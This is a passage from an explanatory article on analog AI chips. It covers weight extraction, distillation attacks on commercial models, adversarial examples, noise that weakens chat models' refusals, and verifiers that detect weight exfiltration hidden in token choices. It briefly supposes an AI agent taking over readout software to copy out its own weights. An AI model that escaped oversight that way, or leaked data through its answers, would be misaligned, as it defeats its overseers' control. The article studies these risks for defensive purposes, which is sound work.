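Reading out weights is much harder on a chip that lacks the necessary circuits. On IBM's chip, the converters at the edge of every grid are a natural place to record its inputs and outputs. To save the energy and space that converters use, a designer could pass currents directly from one layer to the next and convert only the final result.

An outsider would then see only the combined effect of many layers. If one part of a circuit doubles a signal and the next part triples it, the outsider sees a signal six times as large and can't tell whether the true values were 2 and 3 or 1.5 and 4. Either pair would work in a copy, but a neural network also has steps between its layers that don't simply multiply, such as replacing every negative value with zero. These steps make it much harder to find a working set of weights. Lammie and colleagues note that an attacker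 without direct access to the signals would have to combine other measurements instead, which makes their own kind of attack less effective.

The other obstacle is that the formula leaves out some of the cells' behaviour. It gives each cell a single conductance that doesn't depend on the voltage or on neighbouring cells. Suppose a cell passes 2 microamps at 0.1 volts but 4.4 microamps at 0.2 volts. Its conductance is 20 microsiemens at the lower voltage and 22 at the higher one. The best single value by least squares is 21.6, which is wrong at both voltages. Averaging more readings doesn't help, because the error comes from the formula rather than the readings.

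On the IBM chip such effects are small. Voltage drops along the wires and current leaks through unintended paths, but the team could treat these effects as random noise and still predict the chip's behaviour closely. They had also trained the network elsewhere, so it could not have learned to rely on them. A network trained on the chip that runs it might learn to do so, because training would exploit any effect that improved its answers, whether or not an engineer had intended it.

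A copier could respond with a more complicated formula, but the number of possible effects grows quickly. A grid of 65,536 cells contains more than two billion pairs, and in the worst case every pair might interact. Most physical effects are strongest between close neighbours, which would greatly reduce the number. The protection therefore depends on how unusual the device is and how much its learned behaviour relies on those unusual properties, and nobody can tell either just from knowing that the chip is analog.

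### A forum debate about copying

People on LessWrong argued about whether this obstacle would matter in practice. Jacob Cannell's April 2023 post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argued that an AI is unlikely to become vastly more intelligent than people within days or hours. A commenter on the post said that the ability to copy a mind would by itself give AI systems a large advantage over people, whose intuitions and skills die with them.

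A commenter who defends the post's argument, presumably Cannell himself, replied that neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates features of the brain, can save time and energy by combining memory and processor. The densest and most efficient versions would store their weights in analog form, but their owners would then largely lose the ability to transfer what the system had learned. The commenter called such a system more "mortal", referring to Hinton.

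Another commenter objected that this was a small obstacle. Copying an analog chip would certainly be harder than copying a file, but the objector compared the extra difficulty to the work of a few hundred graduate students and engineers over a few years. If uncopyable AI ever became a practical problem, in other words, people would solve it soon after they had solved the much harder problem of building the AI. The objector suggested several methods:

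- Engineers could add connections that read the activations, the signals passing between layers, at various points in the network. These connections would occupy little of the chip, and the recorded signals would help in training a second system to imitate the first.
- The owners could pay once to train a conventional digital model to imitate the analog one. They could then copy the digital weights as often as they liked and load them onto other analog chips.
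- Someone could change the input very slightly, measure the change in the output, and work out the weights one group at a time, beginning with the layer closest to the input. This would take a large number of trials, but the chip would run them very quickly.

The third method works on the two-cell grid. If a rise of 0.01 volts on one cell increases the current by 0.2 microamps, that cell's conductance is 20 microsiemens. The IBM experiment gives the objector some support because it recovered usable estimates for whole grids, although the chip it used allowed good access to every layer.

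The defender of the post largely agreed, saying that copying weights out of an analog chip would be easier than copying a human brain and that the remaining question was mostly how fast and expensive it would be. But the defender added that copying would still become more expensive as designs became more like the brain. On this view, copying is expensive rather than impossible, and none of the participants estimated the expense beyond the few hundred engineers.

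Both sides were reasoning about machines that didn't exist. Of the objector's methods, adding extra connections requires the chip designer's cooperation, while imitation requires only a large number of answers from the system. Loading digital weights onto many analog chips works if the chips behave alike, as IBM's roughly do. If each machine depends on its own defects, every copy would need some retraining.

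In the discussion under the *Hinton* post, a commenter called "the gears to ascension" proposed a similar combination of methods. A laboratory would scan the chip with the kind of equipment engineers use to examine processors, and a trained AI model would convert the scan into settings for the new hardware. Further training would then bring the copy closer to the original. The commenter thought the result might be better than imitation alone but was not sure.

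Developers may also avoid uncopyable designs for commercial reasons. Prototype analog chips already have circuits that connect each weight to a converter, and another participant in the discussion under Cannell's post called leaving them out a poor choice. AI developers want to pool the experience of many machines, which requires accurate copies. A reader of the *Hinton* post, nicky, also doubted that a one-off machine could compete with a model its owner can duplicate. Competition would therefore tend to produce analog chips with good readout, which offer the least protection against copying. The same circuits would also help anyone who wanted to inspect the system.

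### Copying by imitation

Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. A developer records the answers of the original system, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student has its own weights and can have a different design, so a digital student can imitate an analog teacher.

A student learns faster if it can see how confident the teacher is in each possible answer. Suppose that a teacher looks at a photograph and gives a probability of 0.90 to "dog", 0.09 to "wolf" and 0.01 to "car". The bare answer "dog" would tell the student nothing about wolves and cars. The full list also tells it that this dog looks much more like a wolf than like a car. A common way to score the student is:

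L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i, qᵢ is the student's, and a lower score is better. A student that matches all three probabilities scores 0.36. A student that gives 0.90 to "dog" but swaps the other two scores 0.53, so training will push it to correct the mistake. If they had only the answer "dog" to learn from, the two students would get the same score.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows how much ability can pass to a student this way. The company used R1, a language model with 671 billion weights that reasons through problems step by step, to help produce about 800,000 training examples, mostly worked solutions. It then trained much smaller existing models on them. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 averaged 79.8 per cent, a student model with 32 billion weights 72.6 per cent, and one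 with 7 billion 55.5 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, the three scored 71.5, 62.1 and 49.1 per cent.

The larger student had about a twentieth of the teacher's weights and kept most of the teacher's performance on these tests. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples. That model reached only 47.0 per cent on the mathematics problems, so the teacher's examples made a large difference. But all the students were capable models that had already learned from huge amounts of text. The experiment therefore shows only that distillation can pass on a way of solving problems to such a model, not that it can copy everything the teacher knows. The AIME test also has only 30 problems.

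Companies now treat unauthorized distillation as a form of theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported in the same month that it had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. These figures come from the accusers, and they count requests rather than measure how much ability the student models gained. They still show that people will put great effort into imitating a model whose weights they cannot get.

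Anthropic warned that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An analog system would face the same problem. Even if its owners had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added filters, a student model trained only on its useful answers wouldn't necessarily learn the refusals, and the filters wouldn't be copied.

Analog hardware would slow distillation down, however, because a mortal teacher runs on only one chip, while a company can run thousands of copies of a digital teacher at once. If the mortal teacher gave one answer at a time and took ten seconds for each, it would need 93 days to produce 800,000 answers. A thousand digital copies working at the same speed would need a little over two hours. An owner could stretch the 93 days into years by limiting the number of answers per user, although that limit would normally be a software safeguard.

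### What uncopyability delays and what it prevents

An intruder who breaks into a digital system for a few minutes may be able to copy the whole model. A trillion four-bit weights occupy 500 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under seven minutes. Copying a machine that learned in place would take the same intruder more than eight hours of measurement even under the generous assumptions above, and much longer without built-in readout. The difficulty of copying is therefore most useful against quick thefts and against an AI system that tries to send itself elsewhere before anyone notices.

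This protection may disappear if the machine's ordinary software can order a readout. An AI agent that gained control of that software could measure its own weights and send them out as a file. The barrier would then depend on permissions, which are among the safeguards hardware was supposed to replace. To keep the barrier independent of software, the designer would have to omit the readout circuits or put them behind a physical switch that the software can't operate.

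The difficulty of copying what an analog chip has learned mainly delays a determined owner or a government that has seized the machine. They can attach instruments to the chip, query it millions of times and retrain an imperfect copy until it works. They have to succeed only once, because a digital model trained to imitate the chip is as easy to copy as any other file. The delay is valuable if someone uses it to detect the attempt and stop it.

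The barrier to pooling knowledge is more durable than the barrier to copying. If two machines learned separately, nobody could combine their knowledge by averaging their conductances, even with a perfect list of them. This limit doesn't depend on the systems' goals, but it lasts only until somebody distils one of the systems into a digital model.

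## Does the noise in analog hardware make a model harder to fool?

The random errors that make an analog chip hard to copy might also protect it from manipulation. To trick a network with a carefully altered picture, an attacker has to know how the network reacts to small changes, and a noisy chip's reactions are hard to predict. Most tests of this idea have used simulated hardware, but Lammie and colleagues tested it on a real IBM chip and found that their network became harder to fool.

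### How a tiny change can fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. For example, a picture of a stop sign may look unchanged to a driver while the network in a self-driving car labels it a speed limit sign.

The two-cell grid can serve as a very small classifier. Suppose that its conductances are 10 and 20 microsiemens, that it receives 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and that any current above 3.9 microamps means "stop sign". The current is 4 microamps, so the answer is right. An attacker who may change each voltage by at most 0.005 volts lowers both:

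I = (10 µS × 0.195 V) + (20 µS × 0.095 V) = 1.95 µA + 1.9 µA = 3.85 µA

The current is now below the threshold, and the classifier no longer sees a stop sign.

Real pictures give the attacker many more numbers to change. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10, the test set that IBM used, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours). If every number affects the answer equally and the attacker pushes them all in the harmful direction, the total effect is 3,072 times that of a single change. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically only about 55 times that of a single change (the square root of 3,072). This is why a network can cope with random noise and still fail when someone makes equally small changes on purpose.

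### How noise gets in the attacker's way

The attacker needs to know which way to change each number, and by how much. Programming noise interferes with the attack because the chip differs from the network that the attacker studied. If the second cell ended up at 21 microsiemens, the altered voltages produce 3.945 microamps and the attack fails. The attacker could still succeed by lowering both voltages by 0.007 volts instead of 0.005. Programming noise can also cause errors without any attack. On a chip whose second cell ended up at 19 microsiemens, the unaltered sign produces exactly 3.9 microamps, so the classifier gets it wrong.

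Read noise hinders an attacker who has to experiment. Raising the second voltage by 0.001 volts adds 0.02 microamps to the current. If readings typically vary by 0.05 microamps, an attacker who compares one reading at each voltage will get the direction of the change wrong almost two times in five. But averaging 1,000 readings at each voltage reduces the typical error of the comparison to about 0.002 microamps, a tenth of the effect.

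The cell's influence on the answer never changed, so the noise only made the weakness harder to find. Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradient describes how quickly a model's error changes as each part of its input changes, and most strong attacks use it to decide how to alter the input.

### The IBM experiment

Lammie and colleagues used three kinds of attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, applies backpropagation to the picture instead of the weights. It computes how each pixel affects the error, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this within a fixed limit on the total change. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the ones that make the attack more effective. OnePixel changes only one pixel or a few. Square and OnePixel don't use the gradient, so the team could check whether the chip did more than mask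 it.

The attack success rate counted only pictures that the network had labelled correctly before the attack, so the analog chip's ordinary mistakes did not make it look harder to fool. Even weak attacks often succeeded by this measure. On an ordinary software version of the network, two steps of PGD changed about 85 per cent of the correct answers to wrong ones, and changing three pixels did the same to about 65 per cent.

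The table lists the five platforms, from the easiest to fool to the hardest. The real and simulated analog chips gave similar results.

| Platform | Accuracy without an attack | Where the team designed the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% | On the same network |
| Network trained with noise, in software | 87.80% | On the same network |
| Digital accelerator with 4-bit weights (simulated) | 86.56% | On the same simulation |
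| Analog chip (simulated) | 84.85% | On the same simulation |
| Analog chip (real) | 84.31% | On the simulated analog chip |

The analog chip was the most robust platform against all three attacks, but it lost 4.11 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Part of the improvement came from software, because training with artificial noise had made the network harder to fool before it ran on any chip. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a similar benefit for networks on memristors, another kind of analog memory device, even when the designers know little about the flaws to expect.

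As the last column of the table shows, the team attacked the other platforms directly but designed the attacks on the real chip using a simulation of it. Some of the chip's apparent advantage could therefore come from differences between the chip and the simulation. Those differences are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the simulated chip, which the team attacked directly, was still harder to fool than the digital accelerator.

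To find out which noise mattered, the team simulated one source at a time and adjusted each to lower accuracy by the same five points. Noise in the output currents protected the network better than noise in the weights. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input. In the two-cell grid, an error of 1 microsiemens changes the current by 0.1 microamps at 0.1 volts and has no effect at zero volts, whereas output noise is present at any voltage.

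The protection also depended on the amount of noise. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by one point or two and a half points gave some protection, but much less than the chip did. By itself, weight noise had to lower accuracy by about five points to match the chip. In another simulation, the chip's conductances drifted for a week. Accuracy fell from about 87 to 81 per cent, and the network tended to become harder to fool. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog devices more precise, unless designers keep some noise on purpose.

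### When the attacker has the hardware

The team also gave the attacker full access to the chip, including the weights the team had estimated from its currents, and ran PGD and OnePixel attacks on 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures. These attacks worked better than the ones designed on the simulation, so part of the chip's protection had come from the attacker not knowing the hardware. They were still less effective than direct attacks on the simulated digital accelerator.

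Earlier simulations at Purdue University were less encouraging. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) studied crossbars, grids of memory cells like IBM's. They compared an attacker who assumed the network ran on accurate digital hardware with one who had the same analog hardware as the defender. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures the network still labelled correctly on their least accurate crossbar. The fractions are the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

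| Attack | Digital hardware | Analog, attacker unaware of it | Analog, attacker has the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44 | 88.34 | 88.34 |
| PGD with known weights, 1/255 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| PGD with known weights, 2/255 | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 |
| PGD through imitation networks, 4/255 | 18.91 | 30.35 | 1.27 |

When the changes to the pictures were smallest, analog hardware protected about 35 of every 100 pictures from the unaware attacker but only about 9 from the informed one. When allowed to make changes twice as large, the informed attacker fooled the network on almost every picture.

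The attacker in the last row doesn't know the weights, so they distil the network into three others and design the altered pictures on those imitations. When the imitations had learned from the analog hardware's answers, the network's accuracy fell to 1.27 per cent, far below the digital figure. Roy and colleagues do not explain why the analog version did so much worse. Pictures designed this way also reduced accuracy to below 2 per cent on the two other crossbar designs in the study.

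A picture that fools one digital model will fool every exact copy of it, but Lammie and colleagues argue that an attack on an analog chip is specific to that chip, so it is of little use against many machines at once. That may hold for attacks that exploit fine details of one device, but the imitation attack at Purdue seems to have found weaknesses that different designs shared. In another test, though, designing the attack on the wrong hardware made it weaker. The most accurate crossbar still got 43.45 per cent of its labels right under PGD attacks designed on the least accurate one, compared with 17.56 per cent under attacks that ignored analog effects.

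The IBM and Purdue results don't directly contradict each other, because the hardware errors differed. The Purdue simulator predicts each distorted current from the voltages and conductances, so the same input produces the same error every time, and an attacker with the same crossbar can reproduce it. IBM's chip also has read noise, which even an attacker with the same chip can't reproduce. Unlike Purdue, IBM had also trained its network to tolerate noise.

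In IBM's simulations, fixed and changing noise of the same size protected the network equally well against PGD. This doesn't fit the idea that only read noise still protects a network from an informed attacker. The attack that Lammie and colleagues describe also doesn't average many runs of the same picture, which an attacker with unlimited access to a chip would surely try. Until someone does, the remaining protection on IBM's chip is better evidence that the network is harder to attack than that the weakness is gone.

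The same doubt applies to other noisy hardware. In *The Unlikely Hero*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose using the flaws of analog chips that compute with light as a built-in defence. *Decoupling the Dual Impact of NISQ Noise on Quantum Adversarial Robustness* sets out a suitable test for quantum computers. It designs attacks first on a noiseless model and then with the noise included, to see whether accounting for the noise restores the effectiveness that attacks lose to it.

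### Would noise in digital software do the same?

A digital computer can imitate at least some of the benefit of analog noise by adding random numbers to its calculations. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) measured how far each layer's output on a simulated crossbar differed from the digital result. The team then ran the network digitally, adding random noise with the same average and spread after every layer. Against an attacker who didn't know about the noise, this gave about half the protection of the crossbar, so the pattern of the analog errors mattered as well as their size.

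Other software defences did better than the crossbars. In the 2020 Purdue study, rounding each pixel to four bits, which involves no randomness, kept 55.29 per cent of labels right under the weaker PGD attack with known weights, slightly more than the best crossbar. Randomly switching off parts of the network kept 64.26 per cent right but reduced ordinary accuracy to 79.76 per cent. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, randomly resizing and padding the picture kept 44.3 per cent right, compared with 10.3 per cent for the crossbar, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less. The attacker didn't know about any of these defences, so, like the crossbars, they may have hidden the network's weaknesses rather than removed them.

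Test scores can be misleading for the same reason. *Enhancing DNN Adversarial Robustness via Dual Stochasticity and Geometric Normalization* reports that multiplying a network's internal signals by random factors raised its accuracy under PGD from 52.16 to 59.49 per cent. The noisy network scored higher still, 63.78 per cent, under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that normally does more damage than PGD. When a network appears safer against the stronger attack, the noise may simply be interfering with the attack program.

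The standard software defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures during training and teach the network to label them correctly. It is expensive, and Lammie and colleagues consider it too expensive for practical use, whereas an analog chip's noise costs nothing extra. But the difference in protection is large. Tao and colleagues attacked a small network with PGD, changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels, and gave the attacker the weights but no knowledge of the crossbar:

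- With ordinary training, the network kept 1.02 per cent of its labels right on digital hardware and 6.53 per cent on the crossbar.
- With adversarial training, it kept 69.42 per cent right on digital hardware and 66.26 per cent on the crossbar.

The crossbar added very little robustness to networks without adversarial training and did slight harm where that training had already worked. It helped more when the attacker's changes were larger than those in the training pictures. When the attacker could change each pixel by eight levels, the same adversarially trained network scored 16.2 per cent on digital hardware and 27.79 per cent on the crossbar. However, adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to hardware errors. On the less accurate of the study's two crossbars, they lost an average of 10.3 points of ordinary accuracy, compared with 6.4 for networks with ordinary training.

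### Language models

Lammie and colleagues extended their study to text with RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights. IBM's chip can hold only roughly a thirtieth of that number, so they simulated the analog hardware. The model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Its accuracy was 86.20 per cent in its original form, 82.69 per cent on the simulated digital accelerator and 81.96 per cent on the simulated analog chip. The analog version was again the hardest to fool.

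It is less clear what counts as a small change to a sentence. In one of the team's examples, the first sentence says that the detective Poirot answered "no", and the second says that he agreed. The attack replaced "no" with "mage". An automatic measure rated the two versions as very similar, but "no" was the word that made the sentences contradict each other, so a human reader might also judge the pair differently without it.

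Studies of larger language models have mostly tested whether analog noise degrades their output. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) finds that the first and most recent words in a text are especially vulnerable to noise. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that models that refine a whole passage in several rounds tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that write one word at a time. They ran part of their tests on a cluster of 16 analog chips. These results concern the quality of the text, and a model that writes well despite noise may still be easy to manipulate.

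Noise can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) gave openly available chat models harmful requests that such models usually refuse, and added random noise to the signals between the models' layers as they answered. A second model judged whether each answer was safe. The noise increased the rate of harmful answers by up to 27 per cent, even though nobody had reworded the requests or searched for a weakness. One model, Qwen2.5, gave no harmful answers at any noise level. As the noise increased, it went straight from clear refusals to gibberish or silence.

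Shahani and Scheutz think safety training makes only small, localized changes to a model, which noise easily disturbs. They also report that a model's step-by-step reasoning largely survived moderate noise. On 15 competition problems, one model got 4 right without noise, an average of 4.2 with moderate noise, and an average of 0.8 with stronger noise.

The experiment added noise in software on digital computers, and the researchers looked for amounts that changed the models' behaviour but left their answers readable. An analog chip might produce less noise, or a different kind, and its makers could train the model to tolerate it. The paper also has limited support for its claim that deeper safety training doesn't help, because the relevant test trained a model on school mathematics, not on refusals. Still, anyone who moves a chat model to analog hardware has reason to test its refusals again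 on the chip.

At best, noise protects against changes to the input that an attacker has finely tuned to the network. Presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel doesn't require such precision. The model can process the reworded request as easily as any other, so a chip accurate enough for ordinary questions will usually be accurate enough for that one.

Noise has even less to do with a model's goals. An attacker needs an adversarial example only if the model would otherwise behave acceptably. If training has left a model with a harmful aim, nobody has to trick it, and random errors in its arithmetic don't tend to improve that aim. Noise small enough to leave the model useful would also leave it able to carry out a harmful plan. In the experiment by Shahani and Scheutz, refusals broke down at noise levels where the models could still write coherent answers.

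## Can an analog model be inspected and tested?

If a chat model's refusals failed on analog hardware, its developers would want to know why. Digital hardware makes such failures easier to investigate because it lets a safety team:

- read a model's weights and activations
- test one copy and apply the results to the others
- replay an incident exactly
- restore an earlier version
- send the same correction to every copy

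Device variation and drift interfere with all five. The problems are worse for a machine that learned in place than for a chip that engineers loaded from a file, because engineers can still inspect the file.

### Testing one chip to judge another

Developers can test a few copies of a digital model and release thousands, because every copy has the same weights. But two analog chips loaded from the same file still differ because of programming noise. Feng and colleagues ran the main multiplications of Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on their analog chips and did the other steps digitally. Analog errors reduced the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 74.8 per cent on digital hardware to 51.2 per cent, so tests of the digital version would have been a poor guide to the analog one.

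A manufacturer could test a random sample of chips, as makers of light bulbs do. If one chip in a hundred were unsafe, a sample of 300 would miss all the unsafe chips only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of 300 would be good evidence that fewer than one per cent of the chips are unsafe. But a fleet of 10,000 could still contain dozens of unsafe chips, and the manufacturer would have to test every chip to find them all.

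Sampling doesn't work for machines that learned in place, because each one is different. Testing every machine would be slow, since each would need more than eleven days to answer 100,000 questions at ten seconds each. The machine would also change during the test unless its owners could switch off learning.

### Restoring and correcting a model

If an update makes a digital model worse, its developers can reload the old weights exactly. On a loaded analog chip, they can write the old target values again, but doing so will introduce new programming errors, so they should also repeat the safety tests. The owners of a machine that learned in place could restore it only if they had measured its conductances beforehand, and someone could steal the stored measurements.

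An analog chip also changes when nobody updates it. *VeRA+* (2026), a paper on correcting drift in resistive memory, uses a statistical model from IBM's simulation software. After t seconds, a cell's conductance has shifted by an average of:

0.089 × log(t) microsiemens

If the logarithm is natural, the average shift is about 1.0 microsiemens after a day and 1.5 after a year. Individual cells typically differ from that average by 0.9 microsiemens after a day and 1.1 after a year.

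Engineers can correct the average shift fairly easily because it is predictable, but the differences between cells are harder to correct. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports the same problem in another kind of memory, which stores each weight as trapped electric charge. Adjusting the voltage used to read the cells largely compensated for the average shift, but substantial random variation and differences between devices remained. A chip that passed its safety tests might therefore need to be tested again months later.

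Sending one correction to many analog chips is difficult for a related reason. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave a model's original weights unchanged on the analog grids and train a small set of additional weights. For example, in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 65,536 additional weights could adjust the effect of nearly 17 million original ones, so a correction would require training far fewer weights. However, the training adapts the additional weights to the hardware's errors as well as to the new task, so a correction that works on one chip may work less well on another. Li and colleagues report improvements in how well models predict text, which don't show whether a safety correction would transfer between chips.

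Developers could make a correction more tolerant of errors by adding random errors during training, as IBM did with its image network. If the machines had learned in place, developers would have to train each one on new examples and check separately that the correction had worked.

### Replaying an incident

If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, investigators would like to run the model again with the same inputs and look at its activations just before the mistake. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more routine reason for exact replay: companies in finance, healthcare and law need to reproduce a model's answers for audits.

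Digital hardware does not automatically replay a computation exactly, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, make much smaller errors of this kind, and different types of GPU add numbers in different orders.

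These errors matter when two possible next words have almost the same score, because a tiny difference can change which word ranks first, and all the text after it may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, although the model always chose the word with the highest score. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated GPU runs did not completely match their originals.

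Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the multiplications that use a model's weights. In seven test cases, three different Nvidia GPUs then gave results identical to the last bit. With an earlier method, none of the seven cases gave identical results on all three. The new method leaves some other steps of the model unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that every answer will match. The team also found that one model's prompt automatically included the day's date. When tests continued into the next day, up to 37.6 per cent of the prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs, even though the hardware was not responsible.

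*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes another way to get exact agreement. It requires some of the factors that scale a model's numbers to be powers of two, which a binary computer can normally apply without rounding. With this change, two GPU programs in practical use agreed exactly at three model sizes, and the quality of the text was little affected. The paper argues that engineers who need exact agreement should remove the source of the differences, because a check that tolerates small differences will also miss small faults.

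Engineers can eliminate differences between runs on digital chips because those differences come from the order of operations and the rules for rounding. They can't remove an analog chip's read noise this way. If a harmful answer depended on a rare fluctuation, investigators might run the same chip thousands of times without seeing it again.

They could instead record the chip's signals during normal use. A log of the numbers from the converters on a chip like IBM's would preserve the effects of the noise. But for a trillion-weight model, the log would take 3.9 gigabytes per word, assuming the model used each of its 15.3 million grids once per word and the log stored each of a grid's 256 outputs in one byte. The log would also help anyone trying to train an imitation of the system.

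### Checking answers by recomputing them

If exact agreement isn't possible, a verifier can still check whether an answer is close enough to what the model should have produced. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a second, trusted computer that runs the same model. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose a token, the model scores every candidate, and the computer adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so a verifier with the seed can repeat the choice.

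Suppose the verifier calculates a total of 2.4 for "no", 2.3 for "yes" and −2.8 for "banana", so the answer should be "no". If the server answered "yes", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it answered "banana", the gap is 5.2, and something is probably wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on different GPUs and with different software settings to decide how much variation to tolerate. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. By averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, the verifier could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly reduced the weights to four bits, which saves money but can make answers worse.

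More tolerance made the check less sensitive. With one model, the verifier had trouble detecting a small increase in the randomness of the answers when it had to allow for two kinds of GPU. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. One legitimate software package varied about as much as a deliberate loss of precision, so the team left it out of the main comparison. People therefore have to decide which differences are acceptable.

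The tolerance could also let a thief hide stolen data in a model's answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder who controls a server and encodes the model's weights in its choice of tokens. A verifier that rechecks a random sample of answers forces the intruder to stay within normal variation. They estimate that this could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, assuming that the intruder has no physical access to the hardware and can't tamper with the verifier.

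A patient intruder might change only a few tokens in each answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence across answers. Suppose that 20 per cent of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The verifier starts with an evidence score of 1. It might multiply the score by 2.6 after each suspicious answer and by 0.6 after every other answer. For an honest server, the average factor is:

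0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1

The evidence therefore does not grow on average. If an attack raised the share of suspicious answers to 60 per cent, the score would typically reach the team's alarm level of 200 after about 14 answers.

In tests on four models, 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of honest tokens failed to match, and 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. The method still detected every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could change tokens only where the top two were almost tied. On one model, this intruder leaked 0.03 bits per token without raising an alarm in 250 answers. That rate is far too slow to steal a large model quickly, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens.

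Normal variation in answers could be much larger on analog hardware, as the fall in Llama-3-8B's accuracy suggests. A verifier that compared an analog chip's answers with those of a digital copy would have to tolerate large differences, so it could miss serious faults. Generating the answers again on the same chip would avoid the programming errors but would not check the chip independently. The verifier would also have to remeasure normal variation as the chip drifted, because the limit on false alarms in the method of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues holds only while the system stays as it was during calibration.

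If a machine learned in place, nobody would have a trusted second copy to compare it with, so its owners would lose a way to detect tampering and faults. But they would also have less reason to fear that an intruder might leak its weights through its answers, because the intruder would first have to measure the weights.

### A circuit that its wiring diagram didn't explain

Even a complete description of a circuit may not explain how it works. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, demonstrated this in 1996 on a field-programmable gate array, a digital chip with cells and connections that software can rearrange. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he let a program evolve a circuit by trial and error on the chip itself.

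The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone and show which it was receiving by switching its output between 0 and 5 volts. It used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits specified its design. Many people thought the task was impossible because the circuit had no clock or other timing component, and each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times shorter than one cycle of the tones.

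The program began with 50 random designs. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the output. It then kept the best design and produced 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing designs, favouring those that had scored well. In the first generation, the best design produced 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the program for about 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 tests, over two to three weeks.

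To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which to affect the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. His automatic tests missed some other cells because their individual effects were so small, but fixing them all together caused a noticeable change.

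When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. A different design from the final generation came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new location, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He had not yet tried other chips, but he planned to evolve circuits on about ten at once so that the designs would not depend on one chip's peculiarities. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved, but its output flickered when he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

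Anyone could have copied Thompson's 1,800 bits, and the copy would have worked fairly well elsewhere on the chip. But the bits and the wiring diagram left out influences that the circuit needed, so hardware can be hard to understand without being hard to copy. An inspector who reads only the intended connections may therefore miss something important. The experiment involved one small circuit and a simple task, so it can't show how often neural networks trained on analog chips would come to depend on such effects.

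### Networks of tangled wires

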